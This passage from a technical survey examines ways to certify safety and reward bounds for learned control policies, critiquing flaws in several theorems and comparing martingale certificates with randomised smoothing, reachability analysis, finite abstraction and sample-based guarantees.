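This limits how tight the bounds can be. If a candidate passes the upper check, h falls by at least r_max per step on average at every non-terminal state. Over a run of expected length E[T] it therefore falls by at least r_max·E[T], and it ends no lower than K. Hence

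h(s) − K ≥ r_max·E[T].

By the same argument, the certified lower bound is at most r_min·E[T]. The certified interval therefore contains the range from r_min·E[T] to r_max·E[T], however well the network is trained.

If every step earns the same reward, this range is a single point and the simplification loses no precision. Standard CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step and standard MountainCar gives −1, so for these tasks bounding the reward amounts to bounding the expected running time. If rewards vary, the bounds can be uninformative. For example, if each step earns between 0 and 1 and a run lasts 200 steps on average, the certified interval covers everything from 0 to 200, a range that could be given without a certificate. Using the largest and smallest reward within each grid cell, instead of over all states, would recover most of the lost precision.

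The simplification hides a slip in the definitions, which use the reward of the action the policy would have chosen with a perfect reading, although the system receives the reward of the action it actually takes. This doesn't affect the check, because r_max and r_min bound both rewards.

The reported limits on certificate values at terminal states, K = −0.01 and K′ = 0.01 for both kinds of certificate, raise a different problem. In CartPole with a reward of 1 per step, a run that has not ended will earn at least 1 more, so an upper certificate must be at least 0.99 at every non-terminal state. At terminal states it may be at most 0.01. No continuous function can meet both conditions if terminal and non-terminal states border on each other. The lower certificate has the same problem in MountainCar, where the reward is −1. The experiments must have used rescaled rewards, other limits or a less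 strict check. The problem is easy to fix by loosening K′ for upper certificates and K for lower ones, since only K affects the upper bound and only K′ affects the lower bound.

Both studies also give a formula for the expected next value that weights each noise cell by its volume. This is correct only if the noise is first written in terms of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, as in the method of Žikelić and colleagues. For sensor errors of up to 0.2 in four variables, the untransformed volumes add up to 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, instead of 1. The verifier would then greatly underestimate the expected next value and could accept an invalid upper certificate.

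### Policies that jump between actions

The margin m depends on L_π, the Lipschitz constant of the policy, which the theory assumes is finite. The CartPole and MountainCar policies violate this assumption because they choose whichever action has the highest value estimated by a network. The estimates change smoothly with the state, but the chosen action can switch from full left to full right between two neighbouring states. Policies trained on abstract states also jump wherever two blocks with different actions meet.

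Random sensor noise makes the gap repairable. If errors are uniform with radius r and the true state shifts by at most τ, the distribution of the reading changes by at most τ/(2r) in total probability, and so does the distribution of the action. If A is the difference between the largest and the smallest action, one can therefore replace L_π in the margin with

A/(2r).

For CartPole, with actions −1 and 1 and r = 0.2, this gives a replacement for L_π of 5. The software instead computes L_π from the network's weights, as if the policy were continuous. Its margin is sufficient if the computed L_π is at least 5, which is likely for a network of this size, but the study doesn't report the value. With very accurate sensors, such as r = 0.01, the replacement rises to 100, which would require a much finer grid.

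This repair relies on averaging over the noise. It does not help with UniQQ's check that a system never fails, because that condition must hold for every possible sensor error. For that check, the verifier would have to find every action the policy might take within a cell and check each one. UniQQ's CartPole policy also has discrete actions, so its proof of safety needs this step.

### Tail bounds on reward

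For a reward level c above h(s) − K, the tail bound of Zhi and colleagues is α + β·exp(−γc²), where α bounds the probability that a run lasts more than n steps. Their values for the other constants are

β = exp(4(h(s) − K)²/w²) and γ = 2/w²,

where w is the width of an interval that contains every one-step change in h plus the reward. A matching formula covers unusually low rewards.

These values of β and γ are wrong. The proof replaces the rise of h plus the collected reward over up to n steps with the rise in the first step alone, so it loses the n in the correct term, exp(−2(c + K − h(s))²/(nw²)). It then rewrites the exponent in terms of c², but if h(s) − K is positive, that step is valid only for c up to 1.5 times h(s) − K. The constant in α is also slightly too small, because the proof drops a factor of 2 when expanding a square.

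The running example shows the effect if every step earns a reward of 1 and each rise in the error comes from a misread sensor. With h(x) = 5x, K = 0 and a starting error of 3, the expected reward is at most 15. The change in h plus the reward is −4 or 6, so w = 10. For c = 30, the second term is exp(9 − 18), or about 0.0001, and a large n makes α negligible. The true probability of a reward of 30 or more is 0.09, over 700 times the supposed upper bound. The one-step formula, before the faulty rewriting, gives 0.011, which is also too low.

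With n restored, the bound is valid but weak. At n = 100 the second term is 0.96, while Markov's inequality gives 0.5. This split is unnecessary for tasks with a constant reward. In CartPole, a reward of c or more means a run of at least c steps, so any bound on running time applies directly.

In the study's plots for all four tasks, the tail bounds, averaged over 200 initial states, lie above the simulated frequencies. This does not show that the theorem is correct. For a neural certificate, w may be much larger than the changes that actually occur, which pushes the value of even a faulty formula up towards 1. The formula happened to hold in these tests, but its values there are not certified bounds. The theorem's error does not affect the bounds on expected reward, which have a separate proof.

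### UniQQ: proving that a system never fails

UniQQ first looks for the worst-case certificate described earlier, a function B that is positive on unsafe states but stays at or below 0 along every run. To keep it there, Zhi and colleagues require

B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)B(s) for every state and every possible sensor error,

for some λ between 0 and 1.

If the search fails, UniQQ can try a two-step version. It requires B to be at most 0 at the first two states of every run and at any state that follows two consecutive states where B is at most 0. B may then misclassify some states that no run visits. For example, B might be negative at one state and positive at the next. This does no harm if B is positive at every state that directly precedes the negative one, because the two-step condition then does not apply.

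The tests covered CartPole and B1 again, along with a pendulum and Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. Each sensor error was drawn uniformly from within some radius. The study also simulated 10,000 episodes from each of 10,000 random initial states.

| Task | Largest radius with a proof | Larger radii tested (failed episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.01, with the two-step version | 0.03 (207) |
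| Pendulum | 0 | 0.01 (675), 0.03 (720) |
| Tora | 0.02, with the two-step version | 0.04 (1,113) |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.2 (43) |

UniQQ found a proof in every case where the simulations had no failures, and in none of the cases where they did. The one-step version alone would have left two of the failure-free cases undecided. The failure counts are hard to turn into rates because it is unclear how many episodes they cover. Tora failed in about 0.001% of episodes if the counts refer to all 100 million, but in 11% if the table used one episode per initial state.

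The two-step search also took 41% less time than the one-step search, on average over the four tasks. However, the technical report describes a final check for the two-step version that requires B to fall by a fixed margin in one step at every grid state, which is impossible on a bounded state space, as the next section explains. Another condition in the report would work. It compares B after two steps with a weighted sum of the two earlier values, which leaves room for a margin if the weights add up to less than 1.

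### Bounds over unlimited time

Where the proof of perfect safety fails, UniQQ searches for an ordinary barrier function, which bounds the probability of failure from any initial state s by B(s). Its check at each safe grid state is

E[B(s′) | s] ≤ B(s) − ζ,

where ζ = τL_B(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)) allows for the states in between.

No useful barrier function can pass this check. The grid state where B is lowest is safe, because B is below 1 at some initial state on the grid and at least 1 on unsafe states. To pass the check there, B must fall by ζ on average at the next state, so it must fall by at least ζ for at least one possible next state. B at the grid state nearest to that next state can be higher by at most τL_B, which is less than ζ. B is therefore lower at this grid state than at the one where it is lowest, which is a contradiction.

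The running example has the same problem. Once the error reaches 0, it stays there, so B cannot keep decreasing. A reach-avoid supermartingale avoids this problem because it does not have to decrease inside the target. UniQQ's definition has no target, so the certificates behind its unlimited-time results must have passed some other check.

The check for a fixed number of steps avoids this flaw because it lets B rise by c per step. The verifier can accept a candidate if c is large enough to cover the margin.

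### Which of UniQQ's bounds hold

UniQQ computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe, over unlimited time or over T steps. The table gives the average search time over the four tasks and the status of each rule, assuming the certificate meets its conditions.

| Bound on the probability of safety | Average search time | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, unlimited time | 1,282 s | valid |
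| Lower, unlimited time, two-step | 983 s | valid |
| Upper, unlimited time | 1,799 s | conditions contradict one another; valid without two of them |
| Upper, unlimited time, two-step | 1,314 s | conditions contradict one another; false without them |
| Lower, T steps, linear | 1,579 s | valid |
| Lower, T steps, exponential | 1,708 s | valid if αβ ≥ α − 1 |
| Upper, T steps, linear | 1,647 s | false |
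| Upper, T steps, exponential | 1,867 s | valid if T > B(s)/ε |

The upper bound over unlimited time has the contradiction described earlier, in which B would have to be higher on initial states than on unsafe ones. The technical report's loss function and final check both keep this impossible requirement. The software reported certificates, so it must have enforced something else.

The two-step upper bound remains invalid even after the contradiction is removed. Under this rule, the system fails with probability at least 2B(s) + c, where c ≤ 0 limits how far B may fall on average in one step. Suppose a system fails at its first step with probability ½ and otherwise stays safe forever. Let B be 0.49 at the start, 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and c = 0, this meets the remaining conditions, and the rule gives a failure probability of at least 0.98, although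 the true value is 0.5. The proof splits each run into two interleaved sequences and adds their values. This sum may count a failure twice, which leaves an upper bound on failure valid but can make a lower bound too high.

The exponential upper bound over T steps is the Azuma–Hoeffding bound on running time, applied to the time until failure. It holds only if T is greater than B(s)/ε, where ε is the smallest expected fall in B per step, but the theorem omits this condition. For example, a system that counts down from 10 by 1 each step and fails when it goes below 0 is certain to be safe after 5 steps. With ε = 1 and changes between −1 and 0, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.00005 on the probability that it is still safe.

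The exponential lower bound omits the condition αβ ≥ α − 1 from Kushner's theorem. The study does not report α and β, so readers cannot check whether its curves satisfy this condition. If they do not, the networks do not need retraining, because the third row of Kushner's bound applies to the same certificates when α > 1.

These errors affect some of the study's main results more than others. The two-step searches for bounds over unlimited time took 25% less time on average across lower and upper bounds, and 23% less for lower bounds alone, whose rules are valid. The drawback is that the two-step bound on failure is at least twice B(s). The finding that exponential lower bounds overtake linear ones as T grows depends on the missing case condition. The comparison of exponential and linear upper bounds has no clear meaning because the linear rule is false.

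### Training towards simulated results

A valid certificate can be useless. A barrier function equal to 1 everywhere meets the conditions and proves only that the system is safe with probability at least 0. UniQQ therefore simulates the system from each initial state on the grid and adds the term

max(q + B(s) − 1, 0)

to the loss, where q is the fraction of simulated runs that stayed safe. The term is positive whenever the certified safety probability, 1 − B(s), is below q. Training then tries to close the gap, and the verifier still decides whether the result is valid. If the simulations were too optimistic, the term pulls B towards an impossible value and the search may fail, but it cannot make a false certificate pass a correct check.

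Zhi and colleagues report that this improved lower bounds on safety by 47.5% on average and upper bounds by 31.7%. The 47.5% figure comes from the valid rule for lower bounds over unlimited time, but it also depends on the unexplained check. The 31.7% figure comes from the rule with contradictory conditions. They do not define the percentages, which could refer to the bounds themselves or to their distance from the simulated values.

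The reward study uses simulation more loosely. Its loss lowers the upper bound only until it reaches the best simulated reward plus 0.1, and raises the lower bound only until it reaches the worst simulated reward minus 0.1. The best of 200 runs can be far above the average. If the chance of a run ending were the same at every step, as it might roughly be for a pole under heavy noise, the longest of 200 runs would last about six times as long as the average one. The loss term would then stop lowering the upper bound while it was still very loose. Using the average simulated reward as the target would make the term keep tightening the bound.

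Both studies use simulation to set the training goal and to judge the result. A close match to the simulated values shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the theorems are correct, because a faulty rule trained towards the same values would also match them closely. For unlimited time, the simulated fraction also counts as safe runs that might have failed later, because every simulation has to stop at some point.

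UniQQ's plots show averages over the 10,000 initial states. The average of valid lower bounds is a valid lower bound for a run from a randomly chosen initial state. However, a guarantee for every permitted initial state depends on the worst one, and the average may hide a few states with a much lower safety probability. The largest value of a certificate B on the initial states bounds the failure probability from all of them, but the study does not report this value.

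## Comparisons with other ways of certifying a learned policy

Randomised smoothing, reachability analysis and finite abstraction also give guarantees for learned policies. They differ from martingale certificates in what they guarantee, which disturbances they cover, how much knowledge of the system they require, and how much computation they need.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise to a policy's observations on purpose, to limit what an adversary can achieve by tampering with them. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add a fresh Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of every reading. The adversary sees everything that has happened so far and has a total budget B for the run, which limits the square root of the sum of all squared perturbations. If the smoothed policy succeeds with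 probability p when nobody attacks it, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. For p = 0.99, the guarantee is 0.91 at B = σ, 0.63 at B = 2σ and 0.25 at B = 3σ.

For perturbations fixed in advance, the formula follows from a classical result, because the attack shifts the Gaussian noise by a distance of at most B. An adaptive adversary can react to the noise in earlier readings, so the attacked readings no longer follow a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting does not help in the worst case, which the adversary can achieve by putting the whole budget into one coordinate of the first reading. The bound is exact for a game that the policy wins whenever the noise in that coordinate is below some level.

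The proof makes no assumptions about the policy or the dynamics, which need not be Markovian. A simulator is enough for certification, and the observations can be images. The tests covered CartPole, Mountain Car and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. In CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, the certified average reward of the smoothed policy was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under attack.

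The probability p is estimated by sampling, in these tests from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. Even if every episode succeeds, this shows only that p is at least 0.9997, which certifies a probability of 0.9925 at B = σ. Certifying 0.999999 at the same B would take about 680 million episodes without a failure. Martingale certificates have reached 0.999999 for process noise. The sampled guarantee also applies only to the average over initial states, whereas a martingale certificate covers each initial state.

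The guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, so it is lost if the designer removes the noise after certification. More noise lowers B/σ but usually lowers p too, because the policy's observations become less informative.

Small shifts at every step also add up to a large total budget. An adversary who can shift every reading by 0.05 over 200 steps has a total budget of 0.05 × √200 = 0.71. Against this budget, with σ = 0.2, a policy that succeeded in all 10,000 episodes is certified to succeed with probability only 0.46. Kumar and colleagues report that their certificates do not scale with the length of the game.

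Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the adversary at each step instead. Their method averages the network's estimated value of each action over Gaussian noise. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The chosen action cannot change if the perturbation is smaller than

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

At σ = 0.2, this radius is 0.059 for averages of 0.8 and 0.6, but only 0.003 for 0.61 and 0.60. Two actions often have nearly equal averages, so it is hard to guarantee that no action ever changes. CROP therefore also searches the runs that could result if some actions changed, and takes the lowest reward. With two possible actions at each of 20 uncertain steps, there may be a million such runs.

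### Later work on smoothing

At larger budgets, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained higher certified rewards than Kumar and colleagues, especially in Freeway, though the gap narrowed as σ grew. When the exact distribution of rewards is known, Kumar and colleagues' bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, so the gain probably comes from a better treatment of sampling error.

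Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, changed the training instead. Their loss function widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, so a perturbation is less likely to change the policy's choice. In a version of CartPole where the policy sees five frames at once, this doubled the certified reward at σ = 0.4 for budgets from 0.2 to 1. The method requires discrete actions, and each certification used 10,000 episodes.

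The gains were smaller on Atari games. In Freeway, they were clearest when the adversary's total budget was between 38 and 102, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A budget of 102 lets the adversary change one pixel in one frame by less than half that range, or all 7,056 pixels in one frame by 1.2 each. The certificates work on large images but cover only very small attacks.

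In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended smoothing to the risk-averse measure

(1/β)·log E[exp(β × total reward)], with β < 0.

One method solves a convex problem with two unknowns to find the worst distribution of runs within a certain distance of the unattacked one. The distance calculation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first reading. For the two budget types in the experiments, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues makes this assumption unnecessary, because spreading the budget over the run cannot move the distribution further than using it all on the first reading.

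When the budget limits the sum of the absolute perturbations, Li and colleagues measure distance by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. At a budget of σ this distance is at most 0.383, so a success probability of 0.99 is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.607. The formula of Kumar and colleagues covers the same attacks and guarantees 0.908.

Li and colleagues found that moderately risk-averse training usually raised the certified reward. In the Lunar Lander task, results improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8. The reason may be the same as in a machine-repair problem, where risk-averse policies repair the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision. Very cautious policies, however, waste money on repairs. The printed algorithm applies the exponential after every step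 instead of once to the total reward. If the software does the same, the plotted bounds are for a different quantity.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in at a given time. It starts from the set of initial states, bounds the actions the network could choose there, bounds the resulting motion, and repeats this for each control period. If these sets never touch the unsafe set, no run can fail within the time horizon studied.

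In the running example, the error starts at 3 and can rise by at most 1 per step, so reachability analysis proves that the controller is safe for six steps. From the seventh step on, the enclosure includes the unsafe state 10, and the analysis cannot show that the probability of failure within ten steps is only 0.004.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of an annual competition for tools that verify neural network controllers. Four tools attempted some or all of 12 benchmarks. The table gives some of the results for three of them.

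| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | proved, 8 s | proved, 11 s | proved, 7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved, 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
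| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, far more than any system in the earlier sections with a fully checked neural martingale certificate. Reachability tools can handle it because they follow only the runs that start in a small set of states, instead of covering the whole state space. However, the proof covers only five seconds of flight and does not account for random disturbances.

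The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty here, because each enclosure is slightly too large and the excess can grow from one control period to the next. In the CartPole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times, and CORA could prove the property only with the initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. Training also greatly affects difficulty. In the navigation benchmark, CORA needed 180 times as long for the controller with standard training.

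These tools can also refute a property, which a failed search for a martingale certificate cannot do. For the airplane, all three found a run that violates the specification.

The competition offers little evidence about disturbances. Only the unicycle has a disturbance term, an acceleration error of at most 0.0001, and JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant instead of letting it vary over time. Results can also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. A single-pendulum controller passed with three tools that update its action every 0.05 seconds, but failed with the fourth, immrax, which models the action as changing continuously.

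Under Gaussian noise, a designer can still enclose all the runs in which every disturbance stays within four standard deviations of its mean. With one noise variable and 50 steps, a run leaves that range with probability about 0.3%. If all the enclosed runs are safe, then the system is safe over those 50 steps with probability at least about 99.7%.

### Abstraction to a finite Markov model

Finite abstraction divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as a single state. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where the system is in the first cell, so the model uses a range, such as 0.2 to 0.3. An algorithm then computes the highest and lowest probabilities of failure consistent with these ranges, allowing the transition probabilities to take different values within them at every step.

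If we merge the errors 8 and 9 in the running example into one cell, the worst case is that the system is always at 9 when it is in that cell. It then rises to 10 with probability 0.4 and never falls back to 7. Every run that reaches the cell fails, and the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 0.042 to 0.096. If we merge 1 and 2 instead, the worst case is that the system is always at 2 when it is in that cell, so it never reaches 0 and the upper bound is 1. A single badly placed cell can make the bound useless, so the grid has to be fine wherever the direction of travel matters.

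The upper bounds form a barrier function that is constant on each cell. From any state in a cell, the expected value after one step is no higher than the cell's own value, because the algorithm computes each bound for the worst position in the cell. Finite abstraction therefore finds a martingale certificate using standard dynamic programming instead of neural network training. It always returns the best upper bound the chosen model allows, along with a lower bound, and the same model can be used to choose a policy.

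The drawback of abstraction is the memory needed to store transition probabilities between cells. A model with 90,000 cells, the number that Badings and colleagues used for a two-dimensional system, has up to 8.1 billion pairs of cells, although bounded noise rules out most transitions. Checking a neural certificate does not require storing these probabilities. In both methods, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The main experiment of Badings and colleagues compares only martingale verifiers, so its running times do not show whether certificates are faster than abstraction. Finding out would require testing both methods on the same systems, with the same noise and thresholds.

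### Why a bound for random noise does not cover an adversary

The certificates of Zhi and colleagues average over random sensor errors, so they do not bound the worst case. If one reading in 100 triggers a fatal action, the system survives each step with probability 0.99 under random errors, but an adversary who can choose the error makes the system fail immediately.

Smoothing works because the adversary can add a perturbation to the Gaussian noise but cannot remove the noise. This suggests combining the methods. If a martingale certificate proved that a policy with Gaussian sensor noise stays safe with probability 0.999999, the formula of Kumar and colleagues would guarantee safety with probability 0.9999 against any adversary with B = σ. This would avoid sampling but require a model of the dynamics.

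For an adversary who chooses the sensor error directly, the expected-decrease condition needs a maximum over the allowed errors B(x):

max over δ in B(x) of E[V(f(x, π(x + δ), ω))] ≤ V(x) at every state that is not unsafe.

If V also meets the other two barrier conditions, the probability of failure is at most V(s), whatever strategy the adversary follows. The maximum is outside the expectation because the adversary acts before the process noise ω occurs. If the adversary sees ω before acting, the maximum must go inside the expectation, which makes the condition stricter. If the adversary has a total budget, the remaining budget becomes an extra state variable.

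In the running example, suppose that an adversary can raise the probability of an upward step from 0.4 to 0.45 at any step. This increases the worst-case probability of failure from 0.042 to 0.128. The certificate based on 1.5ˣ is no longer valid, because its expected value now rises by about 4% per step. The linear certificate x/10 still falls on average, so its bound of 0.3 holds against this adversary. A tighter certificate can therefore be less robust, because it has less slack.

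Program analysts have computed certificates of this kind for systems with a few variables and a finite choice at each step, such as the gambler and the Bitcoin miner who face opponents in the section on expected reward. UniQQ's proofs of perfect safety for neural controllers use a version without process noise. The clearest of these proofs is for the two-variable system B1.

A verifier for process noise could also cover sensor attacks by enlarging its safety margin. An error of ε in the sensor reading changes V at the next state by at most ε times the product of the Lipschitz constants of the policy, the dynamics and V. For the pendulum of Badings and colleagues, with the constants given earlier, this adds 3.9·L_V·ε to a margin of 5.7·L_V·τ. At τ = ε = 0.001, this enlarges the margin by about 70%. An error of 0.05 would add 0.2·L_V, and V can fall by that much only if the state moves by at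 least 0.2 per step on average. A well-controlled pendulum moves much less than that near the upright position, so attacks of this size would need a tighter method, such as interval bounds on the actions the policy might take.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Disturbance covered | Knowledge needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale certificate | bound on the probability of failure or on expected reward, from every initial state, often over unlimited time | random, with a known distribution | dynamics and noise distribution | a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and a search that may fail |
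| Randomised smoothing | lower bound on the smoothed policy's success or reward over a finite episode, with a stated confidence | any attack on observations within a total budget | a simulator | thousands of episodes, and reward lost to the added noise |
| Reachability analysis | proof that no run fails within a fixed time | anything within stated limits | dynamics and limits on the disturbance | enclosures that widen over time |
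| Finite abstraction | upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure | random, with a known distribution or range of distributions | dynamics and noise distribution | memory for cells and transitions |
| Certificate with a worst-case condition | bound on the probability of failure against every allowed adversary | random noise together with attacks limited at each step | dynamics, noise distribution and allowed attacks | a larger margin at every cell |

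For a policy that acts on camera images, smoothing is often the only practical choice, because nobody can write down equations that predict the next image. Reachability analysis suits short manoeuvres, such as docking or changing lanes, where disturbances are small and bounded. It is worth trying early because it may find a failure within seconds.

If chance failures are unavoidable and the system has two or three state variables, abstraction gives upper and lower bounds and does not depend on a successful training run. A neural martingale certificate is more attractive when the abstraction's transition table would be too large, or when the designer wants to train the policy and certificate together. If someone might tamper with the sensors, the certificate must use the worst-case condition, even if the attacks are no larger than ordinary sensor noise.

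## Evidence from data and from running systems when the model may be wrong

In the running example, the certificate 1.5^(i−10) proves that the controller fails with probability at most 0.0585, provided that the error rises with probability 0.40 at each step. If the true probability is 0.42, the certificate's value grows by 1.7% per step on average instead of staying level, so the proof no longer holds. The bound is also false, because the controller now fails with probability 0.067.

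A looser certificate can tolerate this mistake. The function 1.3^(i−10) gives a weaker bound, 0.159, but it does not increase on average as long as the probability of an upward step is at most 1/2.3, or about 0.435. That probability can vary between states or over time within this limit. Subtracting the function's value at the target and rescaling lowers the bound to 0.094, which is the exact failure probability when the probability of an upward step is always 1/2.3.

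The same method works for any limit on the chance. A designer who knows only that the chance is at most 0.42 can replace 1.3 with 0.58/0.42 and certify a bound of 0.067. This is higher than the exact value of 0.042 for the original model because the designer doesn't know whether the chance is 0.40 or 0.42. No lower bound would be valid for the whole range, since the chance could be 0.42.

### Unknown constants

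*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) automates this for systems whose transition probabilities depend on unknown constants, such as a failure rate. It adds each constant to the state as a variable that never changes. Existing types of certificate then apply without new theory, and V becomes a function of both the state and the constants.

Letting V depend on the constants can make the bounds much tighter. If q is the chance of a rise in the running example and r = (1 − q)/q, the function (rⁱ − 1)/(r¹⁰ − 1) gives the exact failure probability for every q below ½. However, it covers only a fixed q, because if q increases during the run, V jumps up with it and the original bound may fail. A function that does not depend on q, such as 1.3^(i−10), covers such changes too.

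Mallik and Žikelić consider two versions of the problem. In one, every policy must satisfy the property. In the other, a suitable policy need only exist for each value of the constants, so the policy may depend on those values. A controller that cannot measure friction cannot use a policy that requires friction as an input, so a designer needs to check whether the policy the software found requires any constants the controller cannot measure.

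In the main example, a number s starts between 2 and 3 and must reach 90. At each step it changes by a + u + ω, where the controller chooses a between 0 and 0.6, u is an unknown constant between 0.25 and 0.5, and ω is uniform noise between −0.75 and 0.25. The software proves that if the controller always chooses a = 0.6, which it can do without knowing u, s reaches 90 with probability at least 0.9. In fact, s then increases by at least 0.1 per step even with the smallest u and the worst noise, so it is certain to arrive within 880 steps. The certificate is valid but falls by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, so the ranking argument gives an upper bound of about ten trillion steps on the average arrival time.

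The software can also map which values of the constants are acceptable. It splits the range into boxes, looks for a certificate on each box, and divides the boxes where it finds none. In three variants of this example, with up to two unknown constants, the better of two logic solvers took 91 to 144 seconds to settle 85% of the range. To settle 87.5%, it took 154 and 177 seconds for two variants and exceeded the 15-minute limit on the third. The example has one state variable and polynomial dynamics. For a neural certificate checked on a grid, every unknown constant would add a dimension, so checking a pendulum of unknown mass would take as much computation as checking a system with three state variables.

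### Sets of noise distributions

Often a designer does not know even the shape of the noise distribution. The usual remedy is an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that is meant to contain the true one. The expected-decrease condition must then hold for the worst member:

max over P in the set of E_P[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x).

*A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) lets an opponent choose a distribution from the allowed set at each step, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case probability of safety. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) uses a barrier certificate to bound that probability from below, because the full optimisation problem is hard to solve for systems with many state variables. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary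 Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a filter that corrects a controller's actions and bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within N steps for known and unknown noise.

The definition of the set matters as much as its size. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) includes every distribution within a given Gelbrich distance of a best guess. For a single noise variable this distance is

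√((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²).

In the running example, ω has mean 0.8. The linear certificate x/10 depends on the noise only through its mean, and it does not rise on average for any mean up to 1. Its bound of 0.3 therefore holds for every distribution within a Gelbrich distance of 0.2, provided ω is a non-negative whole number.

The exponential certificate has no such protection. Suppose ω is 0, 1 or 5 with probabilities 0.36, 0.60 and 0.04. The mean and variance are the same as in the original model, so the Gelbrich distance is 0. But 1.5^(i−10) now rises by 4% per step on average because of the rare large jumps.

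### Certificates built from samples

A designer who can record the noise can estimate the set from data instead of guessing it. Suppose the error in the running example rises in 40% of 2,900 recorded steps, and that the chance of a rise is the same at every step. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 99.9% confidence that this chance is below 0.435. With the same confidence, 1.3^(i−10) is a valid certificate and the controller fails with probability at most 0.159.

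In this statement, the 0.159 is a probability about future runs of the controller, while the 99.9% is about the recorded sample, which may be unrepresentative. If it is, the certificate may be invalid, and rerunning the proof software will not reveal the problem.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, give guarantees of this kind over unlimited time. They assume that the dynamics f are known and that the noise takes values in a known bounded set, with an unknown distribution that gives every part of that set some probability. The method has two stages:

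1. Find a robust invariant set S, which is a set of safe states that the system cannot leave whatever the noise does. This requires no samples.

2. Find a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and satisfies h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x) for some γ > 1, at every safe state x outside S and for every recorded noise value d. As long as this holds, a run that starts where h is positive stays safe, and h keeps growing until the run enters S.

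The growth condition is not an expected-decrease condition, since it concerns every recorded noise value separately instead of their average. It does make the statistics simple. If h has m adjustable coefficients and the designer records

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

noise values, then with confidence 1 − δ a fresh noise value violates the condition with probability at most ε, whatever the state. The number m appears because a function with more coefficients can fit the sample more closely without being right about new noise. If h starts high enough to reach S in at most K steps, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ.

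A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients. With 99.9% confidence and K = 5, the formula gives the following sample sizes:

| Certified probability of staying safe forever | ε | Noise samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.03 | 1,528 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 22,908 |
| 0.999 | 0.0002 | 229,078 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0000002 | about 229 million |

In one test with ε = 0.03, the largest set from which noise could never drive the system to failure filled 10% of the safe region. The sampled method certified 87% of the region, but its guarantee fell with distance from S, from 0.97 at one step to 0.86 at five and 0.63 at fifteen. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), covered almost the whole region, but its bound of 0.97ᴷ applies only to K steps and is below 5% after 100. For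 one initial state, Wu and colleagues certified 0.94 over unlimited time.

The method also worked on a system with six state variables, but the results were modest. It certified a safety probability of at least 0.8 for 19% of the safe region and at least 0.5 for 73%.

Wu and colleagues prove that the set S is necessary. If a closed and bounded safe region contains no robust invariant set such as S, the system eventually leaves the region with probability 1 from every initial state. This is because, under their assumptions, a sufficiently bad sequence of disturbances always has some probability, so one eventually occurs. Sampling can therefore replace worst-case analysis only until the system reaches S. The designer must still know the full range of the noise, which no finite sample can establish.

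If the dynamics are also unknown, the number of samples required rises sharply. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) replaces ε in the sample-size formula with a product α₁α₂. With both factors set to 0.03 and the other numbers as before, the formula requires 50,907 samples. The result covers a single step and may not hold for up to 3% of the states.

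### Rare transitions and errors in a learned model

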